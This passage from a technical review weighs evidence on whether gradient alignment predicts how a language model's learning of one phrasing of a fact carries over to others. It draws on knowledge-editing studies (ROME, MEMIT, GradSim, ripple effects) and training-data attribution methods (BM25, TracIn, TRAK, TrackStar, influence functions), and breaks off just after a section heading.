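These results count against the claim that a joint loss is needed to produce retrievable facts. They don't refute gradient alignment as a predictor, since alignment might be high in all the successful runs. Comparing alignment in successful and unsuccessful two-stage runs would be a better test than comparing mixed with two-stage training, because those two methods differ in many other ways.

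Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, derive conditions under which training on questions after pre-training should succeed. In their simplified model, pre-training stores each fact under the particular phrase that expresses the relation, such as "is the designer of" or "drew up the design of". Training on questions then teaches the model to treat the question format as a trigger for those phrases. The questions needn't cover every fact, but they must cover enough of the phrases. More phrasings per fact and more training questions make success more likely, while a larger pool of possible phrases makes it less likely.

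By this account, Zhang and colleagues' two-stage models should have done well, because the training questions concerned 5,000 people and so must have covered practically all 24 job templates. But Llama recalled just 19.1% of the held-out jobs. The theory may not predict this failure because each sentence in Xu and Chen's model states one fact, with no earlier attributes for the model to rely on.

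## Whether an edited fact spreads to queries with similar gradients

Knowledge editing overwrites a fact in a model by directly changing its weights. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria instead of the United States, related answers should change too, such as the currency of his country. Qin and colleagues measured the gradient alignment between edited facts and related queries, and found that it correlated with how well the edits spread, with a correlation of up to 0.85. Their comparison scores individual pairs of facts and queries, unlike the comparisons of tags and of training regimes. But alignment only indicated which answers would change together, and sometimes they should not. Most of the queries were also not rewordings of the edited fact.

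### Edits and the queries they should affect

Qin and colleagues used two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. ROME searches for an output of one feed-forward layer that would make the model give the new answer, then adjusts that layer's weights so that the subject's name produces this output. MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts at once.

The queries come from RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built to test what else changes after an edit. It has 2,000 edits that add recent facts, 1,000 that falsify random facts and 1,000 that falsify facts about popular entities. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

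| Task | Query | Correct answer after the edit | Queries per popular edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | Sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | Nicholas Carminowe | 4.7 |
| Logical generalisation | Sibling of Nicholas Carminowe | Prince | 2.6 |
| Compositionality I | Profession of Prince's sibling | Carminowe's profession | 6.1 |
| Compositionality II | Sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Nicholas Carminowe | 3.9 |
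| Preservation | Prince's sibling other than Carminowe | Tyka Nelson, as before | 0.5 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Same as before | 7.8 |

Subject aliasing is the closest of these to rewording. The query states the same fact under another name for the subject, but the rest of the sentence keeps its template. Cohen and colleagues left out paraphrases of the edit itself because other benchmarks already test them. (The example of logical generalisation is a reversal, since being someone's sibling is its own inverse relation.)

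Among successful edits, accuracy on subject aliasing was at least 86.8% for every combination of model, method and type of fact. Accuracy on logical generalisation varied much more, and fell to 5.5% when Cohen and colleagues used ROME to edit popular facts in GPT-J.

### Twelve correlations

GradSim, the score that Qin and colleagues propose, is the cosine similarity of two gradients:

$$\text{GradSim} = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_{\text{src}} \mid q_{\text{src}}),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_{\text{tgt}} \mid q_{\text{tgt}})\right)$$

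Here the source is the edited fact and the target is the related query. The gradients are of probabilities rather than losses, but for a single pair the cosine is the same. The score is a forecast because $\theta$ are the model's parameters before the edit.

Qin and colleagues compared GradSim with the log-likelihood gain, the relative gain and the exact-match rate on the four tasks where an answer should change. They tested LLaMA2-7B and GPT-2 XL, mostly on popular facts. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and then the Spearman correlation, which compares only their ranks:

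| Model, method and facts | Log-likelihood gain | Relative gain | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, ROME, popular | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MEMIT, popular | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.11 / 0.58 | 0.73 / 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, popular | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.01 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.69 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ROME, recent | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.10 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.50 |

The correlation of 0.85 is the best of twelve results. The other three Pearson correlations for the same outcome measure are close to zero, probably because the relative gain becomes erratic when an edit has barely worked. The moderate Spearman correlations for those cases fit this explanation. The association is real, but its strength varies a lot between settings.

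### Two clusters and a shared answer

Qin and colleagues noticed that the points formed two clusters, which they think are probably successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if the score is useless within each of them. Suppose half of the pairs have an average GradSim of 0 and an average gain of 0, while the other half average 0.8 and 20. Within each half, let the standard deviations be 0.2 and 5, with no correlation at all. The correlation across all pairs is then

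$$\frac{0.4 \times 10}{\sqrt{(0.4^2 + 0.2^2)(10^2 + 5^2)}} = 0.8$$

A score like this would separate the two clusters but couldn't rank the queries within either one. The correlation within each cluster would show whether GradSim does better, but Qin and colleagues don't report it.

The clusters might also reflect whether the correct answer to the query is the edited answer, since a shared answer raises gradient alignment whether or not two examples concern the same fact. The answers match in subject aliasing and Compositionality II, which make up half of the popular queries where an answer should change. For recent facts, these two tasks make up only about a third of the queries, and the correlations were lower. However, recent facts also differ in other ways, since the edits are true.

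In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on the text of each edited fact, using ordinary gradient descent on all the parameters. Accuracy rose from 11.6% to 76.0% on questions whose answer appears in that text, but fell from 9.2% to 7.8% on questions whose answer does not. Checking whether the answer appears in the edit would therefore predict much of the outcome without computing gradients.

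A query can share the edited answer and still fail, though. *SUIT* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit, a newer editing method, scored 100% on subject aliasing and 0% on Compositionality II across 100 popular edits, although the edited answer is correct in both. If GradSim were clearly higher for the alias queries, it would reflect more than the shared answer. Qin and colleagues coloured their points by task and describe the pattern as consistent across tasks, but they don't give a correlation for each task. Within subject aliasing, exact-match scores may vary too little for GradSim to predict much, because nearly all the queries succeed once the edit has worked.

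In an appendix, Qin and colleagues compared actual rewordings of a fact: the statement that the currency in DiCaprio's country of citizenship is the Syrian pound, a shorter version and a question. For each wording, they computed the size of the gradient in the 32 layers of one type in LLaMA. The three profiles were very similar, which they take as a sign that the wordings use the same parameters. But the size of a gradient doesn't determine its direction. For example, the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are equally large but have a cosine similarity of zero. The cosine similarities between the three wordings' gradients would have been far more informative.

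### An edit is not a gradient step

The first-order argument for gradient alignment assumes a small step along the source's gradient. ROME's edit is neither small nor along that gradient. It adds a matrix of the form $a\,b^\top$ to the weights of one layer, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors that depend on the edit. At a single token position, the first-order estimate for this change is

$$\Delta L_{\text{tgt}} \approx (\delta_{\text{tgt}} \cdot a)\,(k_{\text{tgt}} \cdot b)$$

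where $k_{\text{tgt}}$ is the layer's input for the target, which the editing literature calls its key, and $\delta_{\text{tgt}}$ is the loss gradient at the layer's output. This would be a more natural predictor for ROME than GradSim, which compares gradients over all the model's parameters, although ROME leaves most of them unchanged.

Even this formula would be unreliable for edits this large. For LLaMA2-7B with ROME, the fitted line rises by 28 units of log-likelihood as GradSim goes from 0 to 1. That makes the correct answer more than a trillion times as probable, a change far too large for a first-order estimate to be accurate. The correlation is therefore an empirical finding that the mathematics doesn't guarantee, and it might not hold for fine-tuning on a new fact.

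It is also unclear whether the gradients are computed for the old answers or the new ones. The formula in the paper uses the old answers, such as "United States" and "English". On a conference poster, Qin and colleagues define GradSim with the new answers, such as "Syria" and "Arabic", and they also use new answers when they analyse failures. The outcome measures use only the new answers. A model could process "United States" and "English" similarly because it has often seen them together, but process "Syria" and "Arabic" differently. Reporting both versions of the score would show whether the choice of answers matters.

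Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not test causation. An edited fact and a query with similar gradients may also share an entity, an answer or a sentence pattern, and any of these could produce the spread. A causal test would have to change the gradient alignment while keeping these features constant.

### Facts that should not change

Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's log-likelihood for the preservation and relation-specificity queries. They see this as confirmation that GradSim matters specifically where knowledge should change. But the same weight update acts on facts that should change and facts that shouldn't. If alignment measures which facts change together, it should also predict damage to facts that the edit should leave alone.

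This result has at least two possible explanations that don't count against GradSim as a predictor. First, GradSim varied less among these queries, and a narrower range tends to weaken a correlation. Second, an edit lowers the probability of the old answer as well as raising that of the new one. The edit may make a fact less likely if its gradient resembles that of the old answer, and more likely if it resembles that of the new answer. The size of the change could then be more predictable than its direction.

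Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, found that gradient similarity (GradSim) correlated with the size of an edit's effect on another fact, ignoring the direction of the effect. They took 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact for each of three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B) and applied five editing methods. They measured the absolute change in the log-probability of the other fact's original answer and the overall shift in the model's logits. GradSim had Spearman correlations of 0.31 to 0.69 with these measures. Those correlations may be somewhat high because the researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts.

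Their own score did better, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.92. It is the cosine similarity of two hidden states, taken from one fairly early layer at the end of each subject's name, and needs no gradients. (For Llama 3, another table in the paper gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for what appears to be the same measurement, but this is still well above GradSim's 0.39 to 0.47.)

This doesn't make hidden states the better predictor of transfer, because Baser and colleagues count a fact that becomes much less likely the same as one that becomes much more likely. Hidden states don't depend on the answer, so they can indicate how strongly an edit will affect a query but not whether it will help, while gradients can in principle indicate both. A fair comparison for transfer between phrasings would use the signed gain on the correct answer.

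Some facts are also fragile regardless of which fact is edited. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught four models false facts through ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, then checked other facts the models had previously answered correctly. The models were more likely to get a fact wrong afterwards if its answer was an entity that many other facts point to. The similarity of the two entities' names correlated only weakly (0.05) with these errors. The study did not measure gradients, but fragile facts like these are another reason to subtract each target's average change before testing GradSim.

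### Negation: high alignment, wrong result

After an edit that makes DiCaprio Syrian, a model should not complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Both GPT-2 and LLaMA did so anyway. Qin and colleagues compared how much the edit raised the log-likelihood of the new answer after the original statement and after its negation. The fitted line was

$$G_{\text{negated}} = 0.80\, G_{\text{original}} + 3.56$$

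An edit that raised the original by 20 therefore raised the negation by about 19.6. GradSim was also high for these pairs.

The score correctly predicted the edit's effect. The two texts share almost all their words and have the same answer, so their gradients align, and the edit made "Syria" more likely after both. But this made the model's answer false. Gradient alignment predicts whether two examples will move together, but it doesn't indicate whether the resulting answers will be correct.

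A denial is a useful addition to the comparison pairs in a test of cross-phrasing transfer. "Orla Venn is not the designer of the Kestrel Bridge" could easily have a higher alignment with the original statement than a good paraphrase does. If training on the original also makes the model more likely to produce the denial, its improvement on paraphrases may reflect an association between the two names more than knowledge of who designed the bridge.

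*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) applies a similar check to ROME-style methods. It tests affirmative and negated edits with both affirmative and negated queries, and concludes that most of their apparent success comes from shortcuts rather than meaning.

Qin and colleagues write in their abstract that such failures are "often associated with very low GradSim". This is misleading for negation, where they found very high GradSim and attribute the failure to it.

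### Over-rippling: the wrong answer aligns better

Qin and colleagues use the term over-rippling for cases where the model also gives the edited answer to related questions. For example, when asked which language DiCaprio speaks, it answers "Syria" instead of "Arabic". They computed GradSim between the edited fact and this query with each answer. GradSim was much higher with "Syria" than with "Arabic", and after the edit the models performed about equally well at producing either answer.

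So a positive alignment with the correct answer isn't enough for the model to give that answer. For a small gradient step on the source, the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one changes by

$$\eta\, g_{\text{src}} \cdot (g_{\text{correct}} - g_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $g_{\text{correct}}$ and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ are the loss gradients of the same query with the two answers. If all the gradients have length 1 and the alignments are 0.2 and 0.6, the step makes both answers more likely, but the wrong one gains three times as much in log-probability.

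A paraphrase with the same answer is less exposed to this problem than a related question about the same subject, because the edit promotes the correct answer to the paraphrase. When testing whether a model has learned that Orla Venn designed the Kestrel Bridge, it would be worth also asking where she was born, to see whether the model now answers "Kestrel Bridge" to every question about her.

### Across languages: low alignment, little transfer

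For the third kind of failure, Qin and colleagues used Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English. They edited facts in one language and asked about them in the other. The edits rarely carried over, and most GradSim values were close to zero. Of the three cases, this one best matches what their abstract says.

This result is only weak evidence that GradSim can predict transfer for individual pairs. Nearly all the scores and outcomes are low, so their agreement doesn't show that the score could pick out the few facts that do transfer. The cause of the low alignment is also uncertain. "Syria" and its Chinese equivalent consist of different tokens, so, as with reversals, their residuals may barely overlap even if the model represents the two questions similarly. A French version of the Venn statement would help separate the effect of different answer tokens from that of different question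 representations, because the bridge would still be called "Kestrel" but the words around it would be French.

### When closeness helps and when it harms

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (June 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues examined the desired and unwanted effects of editing GPT-J with five methods, including ROME and MEMIT. For each edit, they collected related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. On average, the edited models gave the new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should change, but lost 64.7% of those that should stay the same.

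Huang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of two facts' gradients in the unedited model, which they call pre-trained entanglement. It is essentially GradSim restricted to the weights of the layer that the editor changes. For each edit, they averaged it over the facts that should change, then sorted the edits by this average into three equal groups. For most of the methods, edits propagated more successfully in the groups with higher alignment. The link between alignment and damage to facts that should stay the same was weaker, much as Qin and colleagues had found.

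They also measured how close the facts' keys were, again by cosine similarity. Among facts that should change, propagation was highest when the keys were moderately close, and could be lower when the keys were very close but the facts needed different answers. Among facts that should stay the same, closer keys were associated with more damage.

The two factors in the gradient alignment of a single weight matrix suggest why the two measures behave differently. Written as cosine similarities, they are

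$$\cos(\delta_{\text{tgt}}, \delta_{\text{src}}) \times \cos(k_{\text{tgt}}, k_{\text{src}})$$

When two facts have close keys, the second factor is large, and a change to the layer's output for one fact will produce a similar change for the other. The first factor measures whether the two facts need a similar change. Suppose two keys have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, and a gradient step shifts the layer's output for DiCaprio's citizenship towards "Syria". The output for his language then shifts 90% as much in the same direction, although it should shift towards "Arabic". Any such shift is a risk for a fact that shouldn't change at all.

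This would explain why close keys can harm, why high gradient alignment more often accompanies successful propagation, and why hidden states did so well in Baser and colleagues' test, which measured only the size of the change. But the factoring is exact only for a single matrix and token position, and Huang and colleagues describe their results as correlational. They also compared groups of edits, so their study supports GradSim only as a group-level predictor.

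## Tracing an answer back to differently worded training text

Gradient alignment can also be used to trace a model's answer back to its training data. Researchers compute the gradient for a question that the trained model answers correctly, then rank the training examples by how well their gradients align with it. If alignment tracks shared facts, sentences that state the fact in other words should rank near the top. Often they don't, and simple word matching has usually found them more reliably. This is weaker evidence against gradient alignment than it first appears, because the sentences that state a fact aren't always the ones that most affect the model's answer.

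### Matching facts or matching words

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi et al., 2022) introduced the first benchmark for this task, which it called fact tracing. The training sentences came from Wikipedia abstracts, each labelled with the facts it expresses. The queries stated the same facts in simple templates. For example, given the query "Mishal Husain works for ___", whose answer is the BBC, a tracing method has to find a sentence about a BBC spelling show on which Husain took over as word pronouncer.

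They fine-tuned mT5-base, a 580-million-parameter model that fills in blanks, on the training sentences. They traced only the queries that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each query, the methods ranked all the sentences that state the fact, mixed with about 300 others. Of the others, a third shared many words with the query, a third had the same answer and a third were random.

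The baseline was BM25, a standard formula from search engines that uses no language model. Apart from a small correction, it is

$$\text{BM25}(\text{query}, \text{text}) = \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{query}} \log\frac{N+1}{N_w} \cdot \frac{(k_1+1)\,f_w}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\ell/\bar\ell\,\right)+f_w}$$

where $N$ is the number of training texts, $N_w$ is the number that contain the word $w$, and $f_w$ is how often $w$ occurs in this text. The ratio $\ell/\bar\ell$ is the text's length relative to the average, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. The logarithm makes rare words count most. Among a million sentences, "Kestrel" would have a weight of 10.4 if it occurred in 30 of them, while "the" would have a weight of 0.1 if it occurred in 900,000. BM25 would therefore easily find rewordings of the Venn sentence, provided they kept the names.

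The gradient method was TracIn, modified to use cosine similarity instead of the inner product and to rescale gradients as the optimiser would. The embedding method compared hidden states. Each query scores 1 if a correct sentence ranks first, 1/2 if the first correct sentence ranks second, and so on. The scores below are the averages over queries (mean reciprocal rank), multiplied by 100.

| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
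|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| Gradients, checkpoints from fine-tuning | 48.6 | 100.0 |
| Gradients, checkpoints from pre-training | 62.4 | – |
| Hidden states, fine-tuned model | 64.3 | 99.6 |
| Choosing any sentence with the same answer | 14.5 | 36.5 |

On real facts, BM25 won clearly. The gradient method also did best when it used only the embedding layer, which suggests that much of its own success came from shared words. (The gradient of that layer does contain some information about context, because it has passed back through the whole network.)

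Checkpoints from pre-training work better than those from fine-tuning, which is odd because the model supposedly learned these facts during fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that it had already nearly learned many of them in pre-training, since the pre-training data included Wikipedia. It would then have had little left to learn during fine-tuning, and the gradients would have been small.

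The invented facts avoid this problem and also reduce word overlap. They concern numbered entities, each with four spellings such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and 37 relations, each with two wordings. BM25 treats "4" and "IV" as unrelated terms, and only 52.0% of its top ten sentences stated the fact, compared with 99.5% for gradients.

This is good evidence that gradients can be used to match a fact across wordings, but the gradients came from a model that had already learned the facts under all these spellings, so the experiment did not test whether they predict transfer. The comparison also somewhat favoured gradients, because both neural methods ranked only the selected candidates, whereas BM25 had in effect searched the whole training set.

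### Removing the evidence and retraining

A year later, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, questioned whether the benchmark had the right answers. Their method, also called TRAK, treats the trained model as linear in its parameters and scores a source example by

$$\tau(\text{src}, \text{tgt}) = \phi_{\text{tgt}}^\top \left(\Phi^\top \Phi\right)^{-1} \phi_{\text{src}}\,(1 - p_{\text{src}})$$

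Here $\phi$ is a randomly projected gradient of the log-odds of the correct answer, $\Phi$ stacks these gradients for all the training examples, and $p_{\text{src}}$ is the probability the model gives the source's correct answer. The inverse matrix plays the same role as the inverse Hessian in an influence function. TRAK averages the result over several trained models.

On the benchmark's real facts, using a smaller mT5 with 300 million parameters, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. Park and colleagues then took 50 facts that the model had apparently learned in fine-tuning, removed different sets of training examples and fine-tuned the original model again:

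| Removed | Training examples removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 highest-scoring per fact, by TRAK | 17,914 | 34% |
| 500 highest-scoring per fact, by BM25 | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled statements of the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

With every labelled statement removed, the models still answered about 88% of the queries. Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK scored low because the benchmark is flawed. They suggest that the models may combine other facts or learn from patterns of wording. For example, a model trained on the statement that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian may infer what to call a person from Korea.

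The comparison between TRAK and BM25 is convincing because the two sets were almost equal in size. The result for the labelled statements is harder to interpret because that set was about 40% smaller and the model may have nearly known the facts before fine-tuning. In that case, fine-tuning would mainly have taught it how to respond to such queries. If the facts were invented, removing every statement of them would have to reduce accuracy to chance.

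The experiment also needs a control with random examples removed. Park and colleagues selected queries that a fine-tuned model had answered correctly, and some of those successes were probably lucky. Another model fine-tuned on the full data might get a few of them wrong, so part of the 10% and 12% could be due to chance.

### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, worked at a much larger scale. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and traced 5,415 factual queries. They distinguish attribution, finding text that states a fact, from influence, finding text that makes the model more likely to give the answer. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved text and recorded the change in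 the correct answer's probability.

Their own method, TrackStar, is a cosine similarity between gradients with two corrections. It rescales each parameter's gradient using the optimiser's records, and it plays down directions that are common across training texts or across queries, such as those that reflect the query template. In the first experiment, each method searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each fact:

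| Method of selection | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled statements of the fact | – | +0.52 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.620 | +0.31 |
| Gradient inner product | 0.064 | +0.35 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.266 | +0.65 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 |

BM25 and Gecko were better at finding statements of the fact, but a training step on the texts TrackStar chose raised the answer's probability about twice as much as a step on theirs. TrackStar's texts even had more effect than the labelled statements. The same pattern appeared when the methods searched all 365 million passages of the model's training data, with gains of 2.11 points for TrackStar and 0.83 for BM25.

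Gradients have a built-in advantage on this measure, because gradient alignment estimates the effect of one small step. Even so, the plain inner product selected less influential texts than BM25 did. Chang and colleagues attribute the benefit of normalising the gradients to reduced noise. Normalising may also help because their optimiser limits the size of each update, so a very long gradient doesn't produce an equally long step. The test used the same checkpoint as the gradients, so it doesn't show which texts originally taught the model the fact.

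Their version of TRAK also did much worse when it searched more text. With 300 distractors per query, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, close to Park and colleagues' result, but with 19.6 million sentences it fell to 0.001. A score that can pick a paraphrase out of a few hundred texts may be useless for picking it out of millions, because far more unrelated texts can score highly by chance.

For facts that the training data mentioned 100 to 1,000 times, nearly 40% of the passages that TrackStar ranked in the top ten for influence stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the two names in it. When the query was where Alemayehu Shumye had died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model guesses from associations between names and nationalities when it knows little about the person.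 Other passages supported an inference, such as one that mentioned a birth in Amsterdam when the query was about someone's native language. Some were noise, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first when the query was about the city where Cadillac was founded.

A training text could also have high alignment with the question about the Kestrel Bridge because it describes another designer called Venn, or because it makes "Kestrel Bridge" a more likely answer to any question. Comparison pairs with a different fact but the same answer would help detect the second case.

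TrackStar found more passages stating the fact as models became larger and trained for longer. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on such passages. But even for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and is small by the standards of 2026, the passages that stated a fact did not fully match those that most influenced the model's answer.

### Reversing the order of the words

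Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found a case where gradient alignment predicted a behavioural failure well. They estimated influence functions for models with up to 52 billion parameters, approximating the inverse Hessian with EK-FAC and including only feed-forward parameters.

For the query "The first President of the United States was", with the answer "George Washington", the most influential training texts consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote new sentences about the invented Republic of Astrobia and computed each one's influence on the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the answer "Zorald Pfaff":

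| Sentence | Influence on the answer |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the office before the name | High |
| Same, with the name removed | Near zero |
| Same order, but a different meaning | Reduced |
| Name before the office | Much lower |
| Name first, with the office removed | About the same as with the office |

The last two rows are the most informative. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had some influence, and kept all of it when Grosse and colleagues deleted the part about Astrobia. The influence therefore came from the name alone, and this reversed sentence had taught the model nothing about who held the office. The same pattern appeared for gleem, an invented substance composed of "hydrogenium and oxium".

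This fits the "myopic" updates that Berglund and colleagues describe, since the loss on the reversed sentence doesn't measure how well the model predicts the name when the office comes first.

Grosse and colleagues propose a related explanation. A model's lower layers represent the words it has already read, building up to more abstract features, and its upper layers form detailed predictions of the next words. In the reversed sentence, the model has already read the name, while in the query the model must predict the name. If the two groups of layers share no weights, an update to the name's representation in one group doesn't directly change its representation in the other. Grosse and colleagues did not test this hypothesis.

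The pattern closely matches the reversal curse in Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3 models. This agreement is more impressive than in most tracing studies because Grosse and colleagues measured influence before the models had seen the invented facts, so the scores were in effect a forecast. But they didn't test the forecast by training on the sentences, and the behavioural results come from different models and facts. Together, the two studies support a prediction about kinds of rewording, but not about individual pairs of phrasings.

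The order effect also appeared in translation. For a query asking for a Mandarin translation of an English passage, most of the 100 most influential texts had the English before the Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages reduced influence by at least a factor of ten. In the one example they print, influence fell by less, from 0.116 to 0.030. But the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence in that example may have been unrelated to translation.

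An influence function is a local approximation around the finished model. As Grosse and colleagues note, a model could still learn to generalise across word orders through larger changes during training that the approximation doesn't capture.

Word order might also help explain why labelled statements had so little effect on Chang and colleagues' model. Some Wikipedia sentences presumably mention the answer before the subject of the query. BM25 correctly retrieves them because they state the fact, but they would do little to help a model that processes text from left to right learn to predict the answer from the subject. The first benchmark was less exposed to this problem because mT5 uses the text on both sides of a blank, and its training examples hid either the subject or the object.

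Different wording was less of an obstacle than reversed order, at least in large models. Grosse and colleagues found the ten English texts that most influenced an English query, then measured the influence of those texts on Korean and Turkish translations of the query. In the model with 810 million parameters, the texts had almost no influence on the translations. Their influence grew with model size and was clear at 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues tried only two queries, but the result suggests that weak alignment across languages in a small model may not carry over to a large one.

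### Reducing the help from shared words

More recent benchmarks test when gradient methods fail. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier fact-tracing tests favoured word matching, so they added one with paraphrases that reduce word overlap. They also tested other uses of data attribution, such as selecting training data, and found that no method was best across all of them. Simple baselines sometimes matched or beat the attribution methods.

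Yu, Wang and colleagues published a more controlled test, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, in October 2026. They note that BM25 beats influence functions on some earlier benchmarks and loses on others, including Jiao and colleagues', but that these benchmarks differ in too many ways to show why. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts and varied one property of the data at a time.

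In one task, the documents taught the model that a new function always returns a certain value. The queries used a format that never appeared in those documents, such as "The output of f2(67) is". Yu and colleagues varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50. They could also add distractors, which copied the query format but described an irrelevant function. For a fact with 50 documents, the score was the proportion of those documents that ranked in the top 50 texts.

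With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents. With 50 per fact, it found less than 10%, and almost none when there were distractors. The share found by EK-FAC influence functions fell less steeply, from 70% to 45% without distractors. The other gradient methods stayed below 35% throughout. BM25 did well because the unusual function names appeared in both the documents and the queries.

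When Yu and colleagues looked at individual tokens, they found that the gradients did contain the right information, but it was concentrated in a few tokens and hidden by averaging over the whole document. For example, suppose an article has 200 tokens, two of which state the fact and together add 1 to the inner product. If the other 198 each add an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.4, which is enough to hide the fact's contribution.

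A second problem is that the usual loss gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\left[p/(1-p)\right]$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in length:

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

If the fine-tuned model predicts a token with 99% probability, the usual gradient is a hundredth as long as the log-odds gradient. In one model with 50 documents per fact and distractors, the plain gradient inner product found 1% of the correct documents. Changing the loss to log-odds raised this to 35%, counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 30%, and making both changes raised it to 100%.

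So gradients can be used to identify a fact in an unfamiliar format, even among texts that copy the format of the query. But the corrected score no longer estimates the effect of another training step, because ordinary training includes the factor $1-p$. Before a model has learned an invented fact, $p$ is small for the tokens that state it and the factor is close to 1, so the correction matters mainly when tracing a fact after training. Giving more weight to the tokens that state the fact could help with both predicting generalisation and tracing, much like computing the target loss only on the answer.

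*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 attribution methods across seven models and five tasks. It reports that agreement between methods based on gradients, hidden states and word overlap seems to depend partly on word overlap and on artefacts of the prompts. So when a method that needs less compute ranks texts in the same order as a gradient-based one, both may only be responding to the same surface features.

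### Influence without a direct statement

When a method identifies text as influential but the text doesn't state the fact, the text may be useful evidence or the method may be wrong, and it is often hard to tell which. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues addressed this by studying grammar, where linguistic theory suggests which sentences might be relevant. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They tested the models on 15 grammatical phenomena, using pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence with "herself".

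For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues used influence functions to rank the training sentences by how much they supported the model's preference for the grammatical versions. They removed the direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the construction itself, with hand-written rules. They then retrained the models without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data.

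Accuracy on new pairs fell further than it did when random sentences of similar length and word frequency were removed. The difference held for all 15 phenomena in all five models, ranging from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences with the most word overlap, measured by BM25, also lowered accuracy less. For the five phenomena with at least 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, removing 60,000 of them had a smaller effect too, although some direct evidence remained in the data.

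The influential sentences often shared part of the construction. They met some of the structural conditions in the hand-written rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. For the pair about the adults who left Victoria, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a plural subject and a matching reflexive pronoun but no relative clause.

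This experiment includes the random control that Park and colleagues' lacked, and it supports their claim that gradients can identify text that matters even when that text doesn't state the thing in question. It is less informative about facts. A rule of grammar appears in thousands of sentences with different words, so a model can learn it from partial examples. Text about other engineers and bridges could not teach a model that Orla Venn designed the Kestrel Bridge. It could teach the model how such facts are phrased, and so affect whether learning a statement about her enables the model to answer a question about her.

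## Training a model so that a step on one phrasing helps another

Tags, training regimes and edits differ in many ways besides gradient alignment, so a correlation between alignment and transfer can't show that alignment is the cause. Testing this requires raising alignment and checking whether transfer rises too. Transfer must rise for one small step, because the inner product of the two gradients determines how far the target's loss falls, but whether it rises over a whole fine-tuning run is an empirical question. Several training methods should raise alignment in theory, and some of them do improve transfer, but the experiments don't isolate alignment as the reason.

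### Two steps in a row

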